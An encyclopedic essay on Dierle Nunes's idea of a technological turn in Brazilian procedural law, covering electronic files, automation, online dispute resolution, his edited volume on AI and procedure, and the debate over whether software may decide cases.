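# Dierle Nunes and the technological turn in Brazilian procedural law

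## What Dierle Nunes means by a technological turn

Dierle Nunes is a Brazilian scholar of procedural law, the rules for how people bring, argue and appeal cases and how courts decide them and enforce the results. He argues that digital technology, besides speeding up court work, changes the concepts and techniques of procedure. He calls this change a technological turn (*virada tecnológica*).

Nunes teaches at the Pontifical Catholic University of Minas Gerais (PUC Minas) and the Federal University of Minas Gerais (UFMG). He took his doctorate at PUC Minas and La Sapienza in Rome, practises as a lawyer, and served on the commission of jurists that advised the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, on Brazil's 2015 Code of Civil Procedure (CPC). The technological turn has become his signature theme. The term appears in the subtitles of *Inteligência artificial e direito processual*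 (Nunes, Lucon and Wolkart, 2022), a collection that reached its third edition that year, and *Direito processual e tecnologia* (Nunes, Werneck and Lucon, 2024), a companion volume on the rest of the world. It is also the theme of a postgraduate course at UFMG, according to the teaching plan, *Temas de Direito Processual Civil Comparado* (Nunes, 2025).

### Some Brazilian procedure

In June 2026, Edson Fachin, who presides over both the Supreme Federal Court (STF) and the National Council of Justice (CNJ), put the caseload of Brazil's courts at 75 million, according to Brasil 247's *Fachin defende uso de IA no Judiciário* (2026). Andrade and Nunes (2023), in *O potencial da inteligência artificial para a otimização do sistema*, give a congestion rate of 76.5% for the courts of first instance in 2022, meaning that roughly three quarters of their cases were still open at the end of the year.

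Many of these cases repeat one another, as thousands of customers may sue over the same bank charge. The Code deals with this through binding precedents. A higher court picks one or a few appeals that raise the common question, while other cases on the same point wait. The court then sets a legal thesis that the lower courts must apply to all of them. The STF does this for constitutional questions and the Superior Court of Justice (STJ) for most federal law, while state and regional appeal courts have their own version. Brazilian lawyers call the results "qualified precedents", and Andrade and Nunes count more than 2,000.

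The Constitution guarantees a right to be heard (*contraditório*). Nunes reads it broadly, as requiring that a party have a real chance to influence the decision, beyond notice of the claim and time to reply. Under article 10 of the Code, for instance, a judge may not base a decision on a ground that the parties have had no opportunity to discuss.

The CNJ oversees the administration of the courts. A 2006 statute gave electronic case files their legal basis, but CNJ resolutions have since supplied much of the detail, including the rules on AI. Lawyers therefore often have to consult these resolutions before legislation to find out what a Brazilian court may do with software.

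### The turn and the turns before it

Nunes argues for a technological turn in the opening chapter of the edited volume. He reprinted the chapter as *Virada tecnológica no direito processual e etapas do emprego da tecnologia* (Nunes, 2022) in the open journal of the Minas Gerais court's judicial school. He begins by arguing that law has gone through a series of ruptures since the Second World War, and that technology is the latest.

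The constitutional turn came after 1945, when fundamental rights began to govern ordinary law. *A technological shift in procedural law (from automation to transformation)* (Nunes, 2020), an earlier English version of the text, illustrates this turn with the Lüth case of 1958. Germany's Constitutional Court held in that case that a civil judge can violate fundamental rights by ignoring their bearing on a private dispute.

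The linguistic turn reached Brazilian legal debate in the 1990s. Its central idea is that people build knowledge through language and don't just use it to pass on what they already know. Nunes applies this idea to procedure, arguing that a sound decision takes shape in argument among the people it affects, so even a virtuous judge cannot reach one alone. He calls the belief that a judge can do so judicial solipsism. His school, democratic constitutional proceduralism, grew out of criticism of this belief. Its proponents treat procedure as a set of constitutional guarantees for the people affected, and they distrust any arrangement that relies on the judge's good character.

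The cognitive turn goes back to research from the 1970s onward on heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts that lead people, including judges, into predictable errors. By the time Nunes takes up technology, he already has two reasons, unrelated to computers, for not leaving everything to the judge. This helps to explain why he welcomes software that could expose inconsistent judging but is wary of letting software decide cases.

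Nunes argues that once software takes over functions and AI opens new ways of handling a dispute, jurists must reexamine procedural concepts, starting with the introductory ones, and rebuild techniques, always within the limits of the constitutional guarantees. He therefore rejects the "merely instrumental" view, which treats the computer as a new medium for old work. On that view, the electronic file replaces the paper one, the steps of the case stay the same, and lawyers have nothing to rethink. Nunes grants that this is partly right about the first wave of court technology.

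The technological turn is less like the earlier linguistic and cognitive turns than it seems. Those turns changed how jurists understood something judges had been doing all along. Electronic files and AI are new to the courts, and whether legal thought has changed, or should change, in response is a separate question.

### Three stages

Nunes divides the use of technology in procedure into virtualization, automation and transformation.

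Virtualization turns paper files into electronic ones, and Nunes finds that this changes more than the medium. Electronic files leave logs, time-stamped records of each step, which software can use to reconstruct how cases actually move through a court. Judges and administrators can then see which steps are essential, which they could drop and where cases get stuck. Nunes suggests that these findings may lead to a shorter procedure.

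Electronic records also change the law of evidence. Lawyers long regarded proving that something did *not* happen as *probatio diabolica*, a "devil's proof" that nobody could supply. Logs can sometimes provide that proof. For example, a complete login record with no entries for a given night is good evidence that nobody logged in. Nunes also points to blockchain entries, which certify that a record existed at a certain time, and to the Wayback Machine, an archive of past versions of web pages, which some American courts have accepted as evidence.

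In the automation stage, software performs repetitive tasks, many of which need no AI. For example, a program can attach a filing and send the case to its next step, which reduces the time the case sits idle. Andrade and Nunes also list tasks such as scheduling hearings and publishing judgments.

Nunes sees automation and AI working together in tax enforcement. In Pernambuco, a system called ELIS screened 5,247 tax cases in a simulation and found 4,447 fit to proceed and 640 brought too late. In Rio de Janeiro, a pilot system looked up what each debtor owed, froze bank balances, turned to vehicles and tax records if the money fell short, and drafted the matching decision for a judge to review. According to a 2019 case study by Fábio Ribeiro Porto, which Nunes quotes, the system processed 6,619 cases in just over three days, while one civil servant working on nothing else would have needed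 two years and five months. The study lists three errors by the system, compared with a human error rate of 15%. It also gives the speed gain as 1,400%, though 25 seconds against 35 minutes is a factor of 84. The pilot saved time, but every step it carried out was already part of enforcement law.

Transformation is the stage at which new ways of handling disputes appear. Nunes borrows the idea from the British writer Richard Susskind, who contrasts adding technology to old working practices with the upheaval in banking and the music trade. The main procedural example is online dispute resolution (ODR), the use of information technology to prevent, manage or settle disputes. Other examples are software that sorts appeals by topic, prediction of outcomes, and AI that finds patterns in more case files than anyone could read. Nunes also warns of false generalisations, results that no one can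 explain, and discrimination.

### A precedent and the cases behind it

His most developed example of transformation concerns binding precedents. The Code lets a court take up a question, such as one about a bank charge, when many cases raise it, but sets no number. The court's answer is close to a general rule, but according to Nunes, the court usually has no clear picture of how widespread the question is or how many suspended cases the answer will govern.

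The information exists, but it is scattered through the ordinary prose of millions of petitions and judgments. Nunes proposes extracting it with semantic analysis, and one technique he names is latent semantic analysis. In its textbook form, the software builds a table *A* that records how often each word (row) occurs in each document (column). It then replaces the table with an approximation, *A* ≈ *U*ₖ*Σ*ₖ*V*ₖᵀ, which keeps only the *k* strongest patterns of words that tend to occur together. This reduces each document to a list of *k* numbers, and the software measures how similar two documents are by the angle between their lists, treated as vectors. Two petitions against the same charge can be rated as similar even if one lawyer writes "fee" and the other "tariff".

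A court could run such a comparison between the question before it and all pending petitions, and count those above some threshold of similarity. This would tell it roughly how many cases depend on its answer, and it could break the number down by region or defendant. Nunes also sees a use for these tools in studying past decisions. Article 926 of the Code requires courts to keep their case law stable and coherent, and courts could use the tools to see how a given judge or court has applied a precedent over the years.

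A jurimetric report, meaning a statistical study of court decisions, could also help parties protect their right to be heard. People whose cases are on hold will be subject to a thesis that others argued, and if the court picks an appeal with few arguments, their best point may be left out. The report could show a party how much is at stake and support a request that the court choose an appeal with fuller arguments. Nunes says this would help small parties as well as large ones. That seems optimistic, since a bank with ten thousand similar cases can commission such a report far more easily than any of its customers.

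The court may lack less than the example suggests. Andrade and Nunes cite a national database count of 1.7 million cases suspended because of precedents. That total covers cases someone has already recognised and put on hold, so text analysis would mainly help by finding cases nobody has spotted and checking whether the suspended ones should be on hold.

The count would not be exact either. In 2020 Nunes wrote of "much more accurate knowledge", while the Portuguese text of 2022 promises exactness. A tool called PEDRO, which researchers at the University of Brasília delivered to the CNJ in 2023, gives some idea of the error to expect. It works in the opposite direction, taking a long text from a judge and returning a list of precedents that may apply, each with a percentage of similarity. Andrade and Nunes report that it was right more than 80% of the time. If a fifth of the matches were wrong,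 a count of 10,000 cases would include 2,000 that did not belong, and that error rate would not measure how many cases the software had missed. Such a count would still be far better than a guess, and probably good enough for a court deciding whether a question deserves a binding answer, but not good enough for disposing of anyone's case automatically.

### Bias, design and the public interest

Nunes says that the technological turn is complete only when technology is combined with two other bodies of knowledge. One is research on bias and on "noise", the unwanted variation among decisions that should agree. The other is the study of design, especially design that influences behaviour. The introduction to the 2020 English version does not include this condition and places research on bias in an earlier turn. Two years later, Nunes treats that research as part of the technological turn.

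The condition is there because whoever designs a screen or a form influences what people do with it. A summons that opens by stating the deadline and the consequence of missing it in plain words may bring in defendants who would otherwise have stayed away. The same techniques on a settlement page can hurry someone into a bad bargain. Nunes therefore writes that design can foster self-determination or manipulation. *A eficiência qualitativa e o uso de Nudges em comunicações processuais* (Alvarenga, 2024), a master's dissertation he supervised, deals with the hopeful side of this, the use of nudges in court communications. A nudge steers people by the way it presents a choice, without taking any option away.

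To keep such power from being misused, Nunes calls for "public interest technology", a term he takes from a 2016 American report for the use of technological expertise to promote the public good. He models it on public interest litigation, which extended lawsuits beyond property disputes between two parties and let minorities seek changes in institutions that were breaking the law. He argues that the approach to technology should widen in a similar way. Jurists have mostly discussed privacy and the control of personal data. He wants them to also ask how a system affects the public, and to build it around the citizen.

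Courts have a special reason to do so. In Nunes's view, they protect rights through a procedure with guarantees, as well as delivering a service, and their decisions are sensitive enough that technology should have a mainly auxiliary role. He lists the values a court's AI must meet, including fairness, transparency and accountability. He considers the CNJ's 2020 principles important but insufficient until they govern practice from the design of a model to the control of its results. He leaves open who should exercise that control and what power they should have to stop a bad system, which is a serious gap in a proposal about governance.

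### The restatement of 2023

In a 2023 article for the journal *Revista de Processo*, Nunes recast the technological turn as an "interpretive axis" for digital justice that starts from democratic constitutional proceduralism. The article's subtitle refers to a fusion of knowledge for a new justice centred on the human being. Andrade and Nunes quote the article at length.

The main new element is that Nunes wants reform to work from the bottom up, starting with the disputes themselves. The usual remedies for Brazil's backlog start with the courts, and include more staff and money, fewer appeals, more standard decisions and more mediation. Under Nunes's approach, reformers would first use data to find out who is in conflict with whom and what caused the conflict, and would then design the procedure to fit. If most suits of a certain kind came from one company's failure to honour its contracts,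 the remedy might be to change that company's conduct, long before anyone reached a judge. Andrade and Nunes note that many scholars criticise the usual diagnosis for leaving out the mass of cases that repeat litigants such as banks generate by not respecting rights.

Data collected on each dispute, from before the lawsuit to its end, would then show where people get stuck. At one point Nunes writes "interfaces (procedures)", as if the two words were interchangeable. In this view, a procedure is something that people use, and that its makers can test and improve for those who find it hardest. Nunes, who was an adviser on the 2015 Code, also admits that the existing procedural codes took no account of a networked society or of what the new tools can do.

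### What counts as the turn

Nunes's definition of the turn changes between these texts. In 2020 he identified it with transformation, not with mere computerisation or automation. In 2022 he wrote that it occurs in all three stages, though most prominently in transformation. Since he defines transformation as the stage in which new ways of handling disputes appear, the claim that procedure changes most at that stage is almost true by definition.

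A better reading separates the stages from the turn. The stages sort technologies by what they do, while the turn is an effect on legal concepts that does not depend on how advanced the technology is. Logs that make a negative fact provable belong to the first stage, yet they change what a court can reasonably ask a party to prove. The Rio system used AI and saved years of labour but left the concepts of enforcement unchanged. On this reading, the 2022 wording is the better of the two, and any new court system should be assessed by which legal rule or concept it has changed.

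The other ambiguity is harder to resolve. Nunes describes the turn both as a change that new tools are already bringing about and as one he advocates, with due process and the citizen at its centre. By 2023 he mostly means the second. Evidence from the courts can confirm or refute his description of the change, but he needs reasons to justify the change he advocates. He takes them from democratic constitutional proceduralism, which he held before he wrote about AI and which does not depend on courts using digital technology.

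Conflating the turn as a description with the turn as a programme makes the idea difficult to test. *Uso de IA por juízes dispara, mas falta de transparência é lacuna* (Motta, 2026) reports CNJ figures showing that judges' use of AI is rising fast, while only 5.5% of them systematically disclose it. The rise can count as evidence that the turn is happening, at least if the new habits alter how judges reason and decide. But the lack of disclosure is a failure by the programme's standards, because parties who do not know that a judge used AI cannot contest what it contributed.

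## How technology could change court procedure: online dispute resolution

Brazilian law already allows procedure to vary with the case. The Code of Civil Procedure sets out special procedures for matters such as probate, and article 327 lets a plaintiff who joins several claims in one ordinary suit keep some of the techniques from those procedures. In 2010 Nunes proposed varying the procedure by type of litigation, and he thinks the 2015 Code did this to some extent with its rules on repetitive cases. In all these schemes, the legislature designs the variation in advance for a whole class of cases.

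Nunes has more recently proposed that technology can adapt the procedure itself, so that a case need not follow the steps of a paper lawsuit. The two sides could first use software to learn their legal positions, then negotiate over suggested terms, and go before a judge only if they fail to agree. He mentions procedural agreements, in which the parties adjust the steps of their case, as one legal way to do this.

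Nunes's main model is online dispute resolution (ODR). It began in the mid-1990s, when strangers started trading over the internet and had no practical way to settle disputes at a distance. Nunes follows Ethan Katsh, an American pioneer of the field, in stressing that ODR filled a gap and that its inventors did not set out to replace courts or mediation. Software can take over part of a mediator's work, which is why Katsh and Janet Rifkin call technology a "fourth party" to the dispute. The software also keeps data on every case, so a seller can see, for example, that unclear shipping terms cause many complaints.

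### From eBay to Modria

In 2003 the online marketplace eBay hired Colin Rule to build its own system for disputes between buyers and sellers. The company found that most disputes came from poor communication and were simple and repetitive enough for software to handle in fixed formats. Nunes puts the number of disputes at more than 60 million in a single year. Rule and a colleague, Chittu Nagarajan, later left eBay and founded Modria in 2011 to offer similar systems to others. Tyler Technologies, which supplies software to American courts and local governments, bought Modria in 2017.

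Modria's system has four modules. The table follows Nunes's description, with details of the first module from *Sistemas online de resolução de disputas* (2019), an article on the Brazilian legal news site JOTA.

| Module | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Each side's written account, with photos, videos or other evidence | A common record of the problem and information that the parties lacked |
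| Negotiation with software | That record, the parties' interests and data from past negotiations | A summary of where they agree and disagree, proposed terms and often a settlement |
| Human mediation | The points still in dispute | A settlement, or a dispute that needs a decision |
| Decision | Facts, evidence and legal arguments | A ruling (by an arbitrator in Modria's case) |

Nunes considers the diagnosis module essential to equality between the parties. A bank knows from thousands of earlier cases what a claim is worth and which documents matter, while its customer may never have sued anyone. The module should give the customer this information before anyone makes an offer. He compares it to a Brazilian procedure for obtaining evidence before a lawsuit. Both can end a dispute early, because once the parties know how strong the claim is, the customer may drop it or the company may pay.

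Exchanging photos and written accounts gives both sides the same information about their own dispute, but it doesn't tell the customer what courts award in similar cases, which the bank already knows. Nunes's argument therefore requires a diagnosis that goes beyond exchanging evidence.

In the negotiation module, the software looks for common ground and suggests terms. Modria's managers claimed that the "vast majority" of disputes ended by this point, before any human became involved. A mediator takes over the rest. The parties and the mediator need not be online at the same time, which lets one mediator handle many more cases, according to JOTA's *Resolução de conflitos online e o case de Modria* (2019). For the final module, Nunes allows either a traditional decision or one assisted by an algorithm. He cites research by Ayelet Sela that gives some support to this order of stages. Sela found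 that people prefer software while they control the outcome, but want a human once a third party decides.

Nunes cautions that eBay's system was designed to keep people trading, not to be exceptionally good at reaching correct outcomes. In the English version of his text, he quotes a passage by Katsh and Rule on how eBay and its payments company PayPal measured success in 2010. The companies randomly assigned several hundred thousand users to two groups and compared their buying and selling for three months before and after a dispute. Winners traded more afterwards, as the researchers had expected, but so did losers. The only buyers who cut back after a first dispute were those who had waited more than six weeks for a result. This is good evidence that speed keeps customers, but it doesn't show whether the disputes were decided correctly.

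### Low offers from repeat litigants

Nunes warns of abuse when one of the parties builds the platform. Companies that are constantly in court have data on thousands of their own cases. They can use it to predict what a judge would order them to pay, then program a bot to contact the customer and settle for less. Nunes puts the discount at 30 to 40% and says that some of these operations close thousands of deals every six months.

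The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a bank's model predicts that a court would award a customer R$10,000. The bot first offers R$6,000 and may go up to R$7,000. The customer does not know what courts award, compares the offer with getting nothing, and accepts. The bank saves between R$3,000 and R$4,000. On 5,000 such deals, it would save between R$15 million and R$20 million.

(The 2020 English version of Nunes's text differs here. It describes companies that aim to *pay* 30 to 40% of the award, which would mean an offer of only R$3,000 to R$4,000. The example follows the later Portuguese text.)

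With a proper diagnosis stage, the customer would first learn which documents the claim needs, how long a judgment usually takes, and that awards in similar cases are around R$10,000. Taking R$7,000 might still be sensible, because the customer could lose in court or wait years for the money, so a discount is not proof of abuse. But the customer could also ask for R$9,000, and the bank would have a reason to agree, since it expects to pay more if the case goes to judgment.

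Nunes objects to the concealment. The company skips the stage that would inform the other side and profits from their ignorance, which he regards as a clear breach of transparency and informed participation. A bank has little reason to add such a stage to its own bot, so a court or another neutral body would probably have to provide it.

### Oi and the British Columbia tribunal

Nunes's main Brazilian example of ODR inside a court case is the judicial reorganization, or court-supervised debt restructuring, of Oi, one of the country's largest telecoms companies. Oi had more than 65,000 creditors. Nunes relies on a chapter by César Cury in the volume he edited. The court added a preliminary stage in which creditors could settle their claims through an online system. An outside manager designed and ran the system under the supervision of those involved in the case. More than 11,400 creditors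 had signed up by the time the court allowed Oi to start negotiating with small creditors, according to BNamericas' *Oi creditors' meeting and first payments confirmed*. The system eventually produced more than 46,000 agreements.

If each agreement covered one creditor, about seven in ten settled this way. No court could have held that many hearings in a reasonable time, so the online stage changed what the procedure could do. The count doesn't show whether the terms were fair, and here too the debtor probably knew more than most of its small creditors. A Rio judge later ordered Oi's reorganization converted into bankruptcy, according to a document in the state court's files (TJRJ, 2026). The order is weak evidence against the online system, because settling claims could not rescue the business.

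The best-known foreign example is the Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia, Canada, which has worked online since 2016. It handles small claims of up to C$5,000, condominium disputes and four other kinds of case. People begin with the Solution Explorer, a free tool that asks questions and provides legal information and template letters. If they file a claim, they can negotiate online and then work with a human case manager. A tribunal member decides anything still in dispute, and the courts can enforce the decision. The process resembles Modria's, but its first stage explains the law as well as collecting facts.

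The Civil Resolution Tribunal now takes about 8,800 disputes a year, according to its *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025). People used the Solution Explorer 35,146 times that year, and 25% of those sessions led to a claim. The tribunal suggests that many users solved their problem on their own. Some probably did, but others may have given up, and the figures do not separate the two groups.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal has become slower. A 2017 account that Nunes quotes gives an average of 60 to 90 days for the whole process. The average was 277 days in 2024/2025, up from 208 the year before. The tribunal attributes the rise to more disputes and too few staff and members. Software handles work in the earlier stages, but the later stages still depend on people. In June 2026 the tribunal was still working on delays, though its *Participant Survey* (2026) found strong satisfaction in most other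 areas among 41 respondents.

In a 2017 article that Nunes quotes at length, Shannon Salter, who chaired the tribunal in its early years, explained how a public system differs from a private one. People choose to use a private platform, so everyone who brings a dispute to an online marketplace is already willing and able to use the technology. A public tribunal must serve everybody, including people who have trouble reading or have a disability, so it has to offer other channels even when they add cost. More than 99% of participants used the online service in 2024/2025, but the tribunal still accepts cases by phone, by post and in person at 65 government offices. A private company might well drop those channels.

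Salter also points out that a private provider can write its own rules of evidence and procedure, while a public tribunal must design software that complies with statutes and administrative law. Victoria University's *Put people before technology for online dispute resolution* (2019) reports a Melbourne lecture in which Salter argued that ODR needs new processes designed around users and that adding technology to existing systems is not enough. This argument is very close to Nunes's thesis.

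### The disagreement with Susskind

In *My case for online courts*, Susskind (2019) uses "online court" in two senses. The first is online judging, in which human judges decide cases without bringing the parties together at the same time. The second is the "extended court", which offers the public more than judgments. Susskind told Kaplan in *Online courts, the future of justice and being bold in 2020* that the extended court should help people understand their rights, organise their evidence and settle disputes in ways similar to online mediation.

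According to Nunes, Susskind still wants to keep ODR and online courts apart, because a court exercises public power and its decisions bind the parties, while those of a private platform do not. Nunes thinks this separation is mostly rhetorical, because public systems often borrow the structure and principles of ODR, and private platforms also carry out their own decisions, sometimes with more satisfied users than many countries' courts. He also points to Article 334 of the Brazilian Code, which places a conciliation or mediation hearing near the start of an ordinary lawsuit, though both techniques developed outside the courts. By Susskind's logic, Nunes argues, they would have stopped being conciliation and mediation once the courts adopted them.

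*Richard Susskind, Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (Rule, 2020), a review of Susskind's book, gives Nunes some support. Susskind divides the work of a justice system into promoting legal health, avoiding disputes, containing them and resolving them. Rule thinks ODR covers all four in some ways. Rule built eBay's system and so has an interest in a broad definition, but the overlap is clear enough in British Columbia.

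Nunes has the better argument about technique, but courts and private marketplaces still differ in authority, and his own position depends on that difference. A defendant cannot opt out of the law the way an unhappy buyer can leave a marketplace. Salter's demands on public systems follow from this, as does much of the case for holding a court to a higher standard than eBay.

Nunes and Susskind also disagree about lawyers. Susskind's extended court would sometimes help people without a lawyer. In his English text, Nunes accepts that this has some relevance in England and the United States, where lawyers are expensive, but he wants Brazil to take a more conservative view. This is hard to reconcile with his use of British Columbia as a model, since its tribunal was set up to work mostly without lawyers.

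### Conditions for ODR in the courts

Nunes calls it romantic to think that technology will make repeat and occasional litigants equal. He expects the information gap between them to widen unless courts make equality an explicit aim. His conditions for ODR in the courts come from Quek Anderson's *Ethical Concerns in Court-Connected Online Dispute Resolution* (2018). The process must be transparent, and the parties must understand it before they take part. They must also be able to leave the ODR stage in specific situations and get live help from a person when they ask for it.

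Informed participation is hard to achieve on a screen, because people skim explanations as they skim terms and conditions. It matters most when a case moves between stages, because a concession made in negotiation could carry over into the decision stage, especially if the system reuses what parties have already typed. Utah's small-claims system asks the parties which documents should go forward and closes the earlier chat once the court schedules a trial.

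At the diagnosis stage, a court that explains to one side how strong its claim is may appear to be taking that side. Quek Anderson suggests the system could assure users that all parties receive the same information and tools. Giving both sides the same help would suit Nunes's purpose, since the customer gains far more from it than the bank does.

Opting out is the most awkward of the conditions, and Nunes does not say which situations should allow it. British Columbia first planned a voluntary system for condominium disputes, but people in the sector objected that either party could refuse to use it and force the other into the provincial Supreme Court. The tribunal therefore became compulsory, with narrow exceptions for cases that need a precedent, raise constitutional issues or involve someone who has difficulty with electronic tools that the tribunal cannot accommodate. A general right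 to opt out would let the bank in the example avoid the diagnosis stage.

The European Union's ODR platform, a website that opened to the public in 2016, let consumers complain about an online purchase and ask the trader to accept an out-of-court dispute body, though the trader could ignore the complaint. In a 2019 report that Nunes cites, the European Commission credited the platform with prompting direct settlements in up to 42% of cases but called it underused.

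The platform has since closed. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3228* (2024), it stopped taking complaints on 20 March 2025, and the law behind it lapsed on 20 July. It had drawn two to three million visitors a year, but traders responded positively to only 2% of complaints, so about 200 cases a year, out of an implied total of roughly 10,000, went on to a dispute body. That count leaves out disputes that traders settled directly, so it understates what the platform achieved, but EU legislators still concluded that the platform was not worth keeping. Traders' engagement remained very low to the end, according to *The ODR platform came to an end in 2025*, a notice from the European Consumer Centre (ECC) Belgium.

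EU law required online traders to link to the platform, but not to take part in resolving disputes through it. In the more successful examples, the stronger party had a reason to take part other than the software itself. eBay controlled the marketplace, a statute makes British Columbia's tribunal compulsory, and Oi needed to settle with its creditors. This supports Nunes's case for building ODR into court procedure. It is also a reason to limit the right to opt out, at least for companies that are often in court.

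## The book "Inteligência artificial e direito processual" and its editions

*Inteligência artificial e direito processual* opens with Nunes's chapter arguing for a technological turn, which discusses ODR at length. Nunes edited the collection with Paulo Henrique dos Santos Lucon, a professor at the University of São Paulo, and Erik Navarro Wolkart, a former federal judge. The third edition has fifty contributors, who disagree about whether a machine may decide a case.

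### Three editions

The legal publisher Juspodivm released the first edition in 2020. Nunes and colleagues followed it in 2021 with a second edition of 35 chapters and 928 pages. The third edition, from 2022, has 37 chapters and 960 pages and appears to be the latest.

The third edition differs little from the second. Nunes and colleagues dropped the English version of the opening chapter and added three new chapters. In one, Fernanda Bragança, Juliana Loss and Renata Braga map the use of AI in Brazilian courts. Loss and Braga had appeared with Nunes on the programme of a June 2020 webinar about AI in the judiciary, and FGV (2022), a Brazilian research foundation, later published the proceedings. The map was useful because individual courts were building their own models. Andrade and Nunes write that these models have since become public policy through Sinapses, a CNJ platform for AI.

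Another new chapter, by João Sérgio dos Santos Soares Pereira and Adriana Jacoto Unger, applies process mining, the analysis of logs in electronic files, to mediation hearings under article 334 of the Code. The third addition, by Bernardo de Azevedo e Souza and Wilson Engelmann, is about AI in legal practice.

The book had competition from the start. Wolkart, Laux and colleagues (2020) published *Direito, processo e tecnologia*, with Lucon among the editors. *Inteligência Artificial e Processo*, a shorter collection by Alves (2020), shares a chapter with Nunes's volume, on precedents and jurimetrics, by Wolkart and Daniel Becker. Senior judges were also taking part in this debate well before chatbots could draft a judgment. Edson Fachin, who now presides over the STF, wrote the preface to *Inteligência artificial aplicada ao processo de tomada de decisões* (Pinto, Guedes and César, 2020),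 a 748-page collection on AI in decision-making.

### The seven parts

Part I is about the technological turn. Nunes's chapter comes first, followed by a chapter on AI in the judiciary by Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the STJ.

Part II covers ODR and procedural agreements. César Cury, a Rio appeal judge, writes about Oi's reorganization, and Isadora Werneck asks whether consumers must complain on an online platform before they have the "interest" in suing that Brazilian law requires of a plaintiff. If courts require a prior complaint, consumers cannot take a case to a judge until they have used the platform.

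The eight chapters of Part III deal with procedural guarantees. Nunes and Larissa Holanda Andrade Rodrigues write about using design to give effect to the right to be heard.

Part IV is more mixed. Fredie Didier Jr., a leading procedural scholar, and Rafael Alexandria de Oliveira discuss using blockchain to store electronic documents, while Francisco de Mesquita Laux considers how far a court's jurisdiction extends over social networks. The part's heading also includes jurimetrics, although the chapters with that word in their titles are in Parts III and VI.

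Part V has eight chapters on automated decisions and algorithmic bias, including one by Lucon on transparency and accountability. Part VI covers appeals and precedents. In it, Antônio Aurélio de Souza Viana and Patrícia Sekhon consider algorithmic decisions in light of the legal theory of Ronald Dworkin, the American philosopher who imagined an ideal judge called Hercules. They call the machine that makes such decisions "e-Hercules". Part VII has one chapter, on enforcement, by Nunes and Tatiane Costa de Andrade.

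Nunes wrote or co-wrote six of the 37 chapters, and those six fill more than a fifth of the book. The other contributors include scholars, practising lawyers and several judges. The judges include Cueva, Cury, the federal judge Isabela Ferrari and Paulo de Tarso Sanseverino, who sat on the STJ until his death in 2023. Some of these judges wrote about tools that their own courts were building or using.

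### May a machine decide?

The Constitution makes a judgment without reasons void, and article 489 of the Code lists what does not count as reasons. A judge may not quote a statute without connecting it to the case, or use stock phrases that would justify any decision. The judgment must answer every argument that could change the result. If it applies a precedent, it must identify the grounds of that precedent and show that the case fits them. A tired judge could easily fail these tests, and so could software that recognises a suit over a bank charge and pastes in an earlier judgment.

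Nunes and Ana Luiza Marques ask in the title of the book's longest chapter, which runs to 46 pages, whether these reasons can be automated. More broadly, Nunes wants technology to stay mainly auxiliary, as in his proposals for sorting appeals and counting similar cases.

Rômulo Valentini's title is more hopeful and refers to the potential of automated decision systems to raise the quality of justice. He had already written a doctoral thesis on the subject at UFMG, *Julgamento por computadores?* (Valentini, 2017), while working at a labour court in Belo Horizonte. In it he asked whether software could write judgments that met the standard of article 489, at least in simple cases outside criminal law. The techniques he considered included decision trees and case-based reasoning, in which a program finds similar past cases and adapts their solutions. He concluded that the technology of the time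 already allowed substantial automation of petitions and judgments, at least as efficiently as human work.

In Valentini's scheme, people would hold hearings, take evidence and establish which facts are in dispute, and the system would use this input to produce the judgment. On appeal, a panel of judges, with or without software, would check whether the evidence had proved the facts and whether the system had applied the right law to them. Judges who no longer had to draft judgments could spend their time on evidence and on helping the parties settle. Valentini thought Brazil might then reconsider its expensive structure of four levels of appeal.

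He also expected the scheme to change how lawyers write. Some lawyers file long, convoluted documents to slow a case and exhaust the judge and the other side. That tactic would stop working once a computer could process them almost instantly.

Valentini quotes an objection by Paulo Nader, who wrote an introductory law textbook. Nader thought computers had nothing to offer when a case only required the automatic application of a statute, because they were useful for complex questions. But he also thought they lacked the sensitivity and intuition to judge another person's conduct in complex cases. The first half of this argument no longer holds, because Brazil's courts have so many nearly identical suits that automation would save the most work in simple cases.

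A better objection to the line between input and output is that the legal rule determines which facts matter, so a judge who collects the facts and leaves the law to software may collect the wrong ones. For example, a customer might say that her contract never mentioned a bank charge, but the system has grouped her suit with thousands of others about whether such charges are lawful. The judge could establish beyond doubt at the hearing that the bank took the money, and still rule on whether such charges are lawful instead of whether her contract mentioned this one. The appeal panel could correct the mistake, but might miss it if it relied on the same system.

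Valentini, writing as a labour lawyer, worried about the future of the legal profession. Brazil had more than 1,200 law schools and over a million lawyers. He expected less demand for those who mostly fit facts and rules into standard documents, and more for those who develop new arguments. The Constitution promises workers protection from automation "in the form of the law", but Congress had not passed the necessary statute, and the STF had held that the promise did not cover technological innovation in general. Valentini criticised that ruling. He also asked how jurists could justify special protection for themselves when bus fare collectors and petrol station attendants faced the same threat.

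### The case against automated decisions

Ávila and Corazza (2022), in an article from outside the book, *Os vieses algorítmicos na função decisória dos sistemas de inteligência artificial*, start from democratic constitutional proceduralism, the school to which Nunes belongs. They use Valentini's description of an algorithm as a finite series of steps that turns input into output, but reach the opposite conclusion, that AI in law should keep to organising, advising and analysing, and should not decide.

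Their first reason is bias. Every model simplifies the world, and its designers choose what to leave out. Ávila and Corazza cite the American writer Cathy O'Neil's example of a model that rated teachers in Washington's schools largely by their students' test scores. The model did not measure how well a teacher engaged a class or helped students with problems at home. The data can also be biased. If past decisions were discriminatory, a model that learns from them accurately will discriminate too, and adding more data of the same kind will not help.

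Human judges are biased too, so the question is whether the software would make worse errors than the judge it replaces. Software still calls for extra caution because a faulty model shared by many courts repeats its error in all of them, whereas one judge's prejudice affects the cases in one court.

Ávila and Corazza also object because due process requires the parties to share control over how a decision is made, which they cannot do if nobody can see how the system works. They attribute this danger to the current state of the technology, so more transparent software would weaken their objection.

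Nunes's criticism of judicial solipsism supports a more durable version. By its logic, a fully transparent machine that ignores the parties' arguments is no better than a judge who ignores them. Even this version does not exclude every machine, because a language model can now write a reply to each argument in a petition, which was hard to imagine in a court when the third edition came out. It is harder to establish whether the argument had any real influence on the result, and this is true of both machines and judges.

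The line between assistance and decision is also less clear than Nunes's position requires. A judge who receives a finished draft formally keeps the power to decide, but research on anchoring, one of the biases behind the cognitive turn, suggests that people stay close to the first answer they see. A list of suggested precedents has a similar but milder effect, because the judge may never look at the ones the software left out. To keep AI auxiliary in practice, a court would have to check how often judges reject or change its output, because requiring a human signature would not be enough.

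### A statute, a type of algorithm and an explanation

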